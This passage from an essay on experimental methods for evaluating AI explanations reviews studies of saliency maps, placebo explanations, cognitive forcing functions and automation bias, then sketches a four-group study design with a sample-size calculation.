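Comparing people who see maps with people who don't still can't show that the content of the map matters, because a coloured overlay may itself make people look longer at the picture or make the software seem better founded. *Sparks of Explainability* explains that Colin and colleagues included control maps in their experiments because of the possible effect on looking time. The control maps did not help people predict the model, so extra engagement with the task can't explain the advantage of Grad-CAM on the huskies.

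Medicine uses placebos for the same purpose, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) applies the idea to written explanations. Participants judged how large a model's error was. All of them saw the input data, SHAP scores and performance figures. Some also got a written explanation of the case, and others got a placebo, which was an explanation of a different case.

| Written explanation | Correct judgements | Average confidence |
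|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither the genuine nor the mismatched explanations made a measurable difference to accuracy. Genuine explanations made people significantly more confident than no explanation, while the increase from mismatched ones fell just short of significance. The difference in confidence between the two could be due to chance, so people may have gained confidence merely from having something to read, although a larger study might find that genuine explanations add something. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a similar result by Lai and Tan, in which highlighted words made people trust a system's predictions more even when the words were random.

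Mismatched explanations work less well as a placebo for images, because a map made for a different photograph would often mark an empty patch of sky, and people would notice the mismatch at once. A map that marks the most conspicuous object is a more believable placebo. It is also hard for a faithful map to outperform, because in many photographs both would mark the same object.

### Answering before seeing the advice

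The researcher can also ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. This helps to separate automation bias from confirmation bias, but it may also change how people treat the advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this step as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", which are features that make people think before they accept advice. For each meal they saw, the 199 crowd workers in the analysis chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right for 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, after waiting 30 seconds, or if they clicked a button.

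| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person right | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: person right | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think followed it less often, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion. Over all meals, forcing people to think made no clear difference to how often they were right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, this implies that people who were forced to think were right about five percentage points less often when the AI was right. They seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad.

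The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a delay. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. People also resisted wrong advice best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to choose a design by its ratings.

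Thinking first may make people less likely to defer to the AI but more prone to confirmation bias. The researchers expected people to form a guess during the 30 seconds and then check whether the explanation supported it, and a person who has already guessed has a view to defend. The experiment did not measure confirmation bias. It also used no saliency maps, and a vague blob on a photograph is probably easier to read as support for a guess than a list of ingredients is.

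Asking participants for an answer before they see the advice can influence their later answers. A researcher can avoid this by collecting first answers from a separate group. Those answers show which photographs people tend to get wrong, but not what a particular participant thought before seeing the advice.

### Practice, feedback and prior beliefs

People often predict a good model's output well without understanding the model, because they and the model both give the right answer. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, call this belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by how believable it seems instead of whether it follows from the evidence. They addressed it by including a model that behaves in a way nobody would expect.

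The models answered questions about short passages of text. One was a good model. The other always picked out the question's last word where it first appeared in the passage. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded", while a person would look for a date. Some passages contained an added sentence designed to fool a model but not a human reader. The 123 crowd workers predicted the model's answer, either from the text alone or with the ten most important words highlighted. After each question, they saw the model's actual answer.

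| Share of model answers predicted correctly | No highlights | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model, misleading sentence added | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Last-word model, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Last-word model, misleading sentence added | 12% | 72% | 63% |

The ranking of Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient depended on whether participants could rely on what they already believed. The plain gradient was clearly better with the last-word model, but a researcher who tested only the good model would conclude that Integrated Gradients explains models better.

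Without highlights, feedback did not teach people the strange rule, and they kept giving the true answer far more often than the model's. With highlights, their accuracy rose after about 15 examples, so González and colleagues left those examples out of their analysis. A study that stops after ten trials may therefore miss a real benefit.

However, the highlights probably gave away some of the answers. With the good model and ordinary passages, people without highlights gave the true answer to 46% of the questions, while people with highlights gave it to more than 80%. The group with highlights may simply have looked for the answer among the ten highlighted words, which requires no understanding of how the model works.

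Colin and colleagues removed the maps before the test so that people couldn't read the answers off them. González and colleagues object that people then need far more examples than an experiment can offer, and fall back on their beliefs when they can't learn the rule. Both problems are real, since a test may measure how well people read off an answer if it includes the maps, or how well they remember a few pictures if it doesn't.

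Alqaraawi and colleagues also showed maps only for the examples. Participants named two or three features they thought the network responded to, and the researchers counted how many were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, rather than general properties such as colour or image quality. The share was 83.9% among people who had seen maps and 54.6% among the others. Maps therefore had a large effect on which features people thought the network used, but they improved people's predictions by less than six points and left their confidence unchanged. Based on the difference in the features people named, the researchers caution that maps may draw attention away from contrast and lighting.

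### Instructions, payment and expertise

Instructions influence how closely people look at an explanation. Participants in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues had to write down features before every prediction, which probably made them examine the examples more carefully than an ordinary user would. Any task in which people predict the model's output has a similar effect.

Asking people to think aloud may change which explanations they prefer. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people do this while making their own decisions about the meals. Eight preferred the explanation that showed similar meals, unlike the crowd workers who made the same decisions in silence. People who predicted the AI's decisions had also preferred that explanation. The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations. But the group was tiny and mostly graduate students, so the difference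 may have other causes.

Crowd workers earn more per hour the faster they finish, so they have a reason to hurry. González and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people under time pressure rely more on prior beliefs. Hurried people may also accept advice to save effort, so low or flat pay could increase both confirmation bias and automation bias. Researchers often use bonuses to counter this. Alqaraawi and colleagues paid £8 plus 50 pence for each correct prediction, and *To Trust or to Think* offered $3 to the best performer in each batch. None of these studies varied the payment, so they can't show how much a bonus helps.

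The best evidence for blaming automation bias on participants' lack of interest comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), which reviewed studies of AI that helps people analyse data. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four had tested experts on work that matched their jobs. Most of the nine had tested crowd workers on decisions they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts on tasks unrelated to their work. When experts did their own kind of work and still showed automation bias, it was weaker.

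Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from people who have no reason to check the advice. This is plausible, but their count is weak evidence for it. Their list of nine studies includes one study twice, and their breakdown by type of participant adds up to ten. More importantly, the crowd workers differed from the experts in pay, knowledge and how well the task suited them, all at once. Many of the crowd workers also had to predict the future, which is harder to check than a diagnosis. Expertise in a suitable task doesn't always prevent the bias either, since radiologists in the mammogram experiment often followed wrong advice.

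There is little direct evidence on how expertise affects people's judgement of saliency maps. At least 61.8% of the experiments in Müller's review tested laypeople, and only one compared levels of expertise in the subject of the images. In that experiment, radiologists with more expertise benefited from finely detailed maps, while those with less did better with ordinary heatmaps than with colours that stood for "fracture" and "no fracture".

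### A design for comparing two methods

Suppose a team wants to know whether saliency method A or method B better helps people decide whether a classifier has labelled a photograph correctly. They assign each participant at random to one of four groups. The first group sees only the photograph and the label, the second also sees an object map, the third also sees a map from method A, and the fourth also sees a map from method B. Everyone judges the same 40 photographs.

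| Element | What it rules out | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| 20 right labels and 20 wrong ones | A good score for accepting everything | No company would release a classifier that is wrong half the time |
| Familiar objects on which earlier volunteers disagreed | Participants with no opinion, and photographs too easy to reveal anything | Leaves out the easy pictures that are most common in practice |
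| Half of the wrong labels caused by the background, half by similar classes | A tie that arises only because no map could have helped | Mistakes caused by the background are probably rarer in use |
| A group that sees only the label | Crediting the maps with the effect of the label | Very little, since much software shows only a label |
| A group with object maps | A benefit that any coloured overlay would have produced | Nobody would use such maps in a product |
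| The same colours and the same highlighted area for all maps | A win for the more attractive display | Developers would choose the best display for each method |
| Half of each group answers before seeing the label | Confusing deference with people's own mistakes | Users rarely commit themselves first, and doing so may change their behaviour |
| Half of each group judges whether the label is wrong instead of right | A habit of saying yes | An unnatural question |
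| Ten practice photographs with feedback, then no feedback | Confusion about the task, and learning the error rate during the test | Users of real software find out about some of its mistakes |
| The same bonus for every correct judgement | Careless acceptance to save time | In practice, one kind of mistake is often far more expensive |
| Questions about preference only at the end | Ratings that influence the judgements | Almost nothing |

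To find out which wrong labels the background caused, the team can replace the background and see whether the model's label changes. They shouldn't use the saliency maps for this, because they are testing those maps.

The main results are the shares of right and wrong labels that each group accepts. If people with method A accept more of both than people with method B, A has made them more trusting but not necessarily better judges. If they accept fewer wrong labels and just as many right ones, A is the more useful method for this task. Researchers can use the half of each group that answered first to check whether people accepted wrong labels against their own judgement. They can also compare the two halves to see how much answering first changed people's behaviour.

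The number of participants depends heavily on the share of wrong labels. Suppose people accept 50% of the wrong labels with one method and 40% with the other, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If all answers were independent, each group would have to give

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\cdot 0.5 + 0.4\cdot 0.6)}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 384$$

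answers about wrong labels. Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people accept more than others. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.1 and each person judges $m$ wrong labels, the team has to multiply this number by $1 + 0.1\,(m-1)$. With 20 wrong labels per person, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,114 answers, or 56 people. The four groups together need 224.

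With a realistic classifier that is right 90% of the time, each person would see only 4 wrong labels among the 40. The factor falls to 1.3, but each group needs about 125 people, for a total of 500. Differences between photographs would raise both totals. Four wrong labels are also too few to represent the mistakes a classifier makes. A team with a limited budget could run the balanced experiment first, then test only the better method at the realistic error rate, against a group that sees the label alone.
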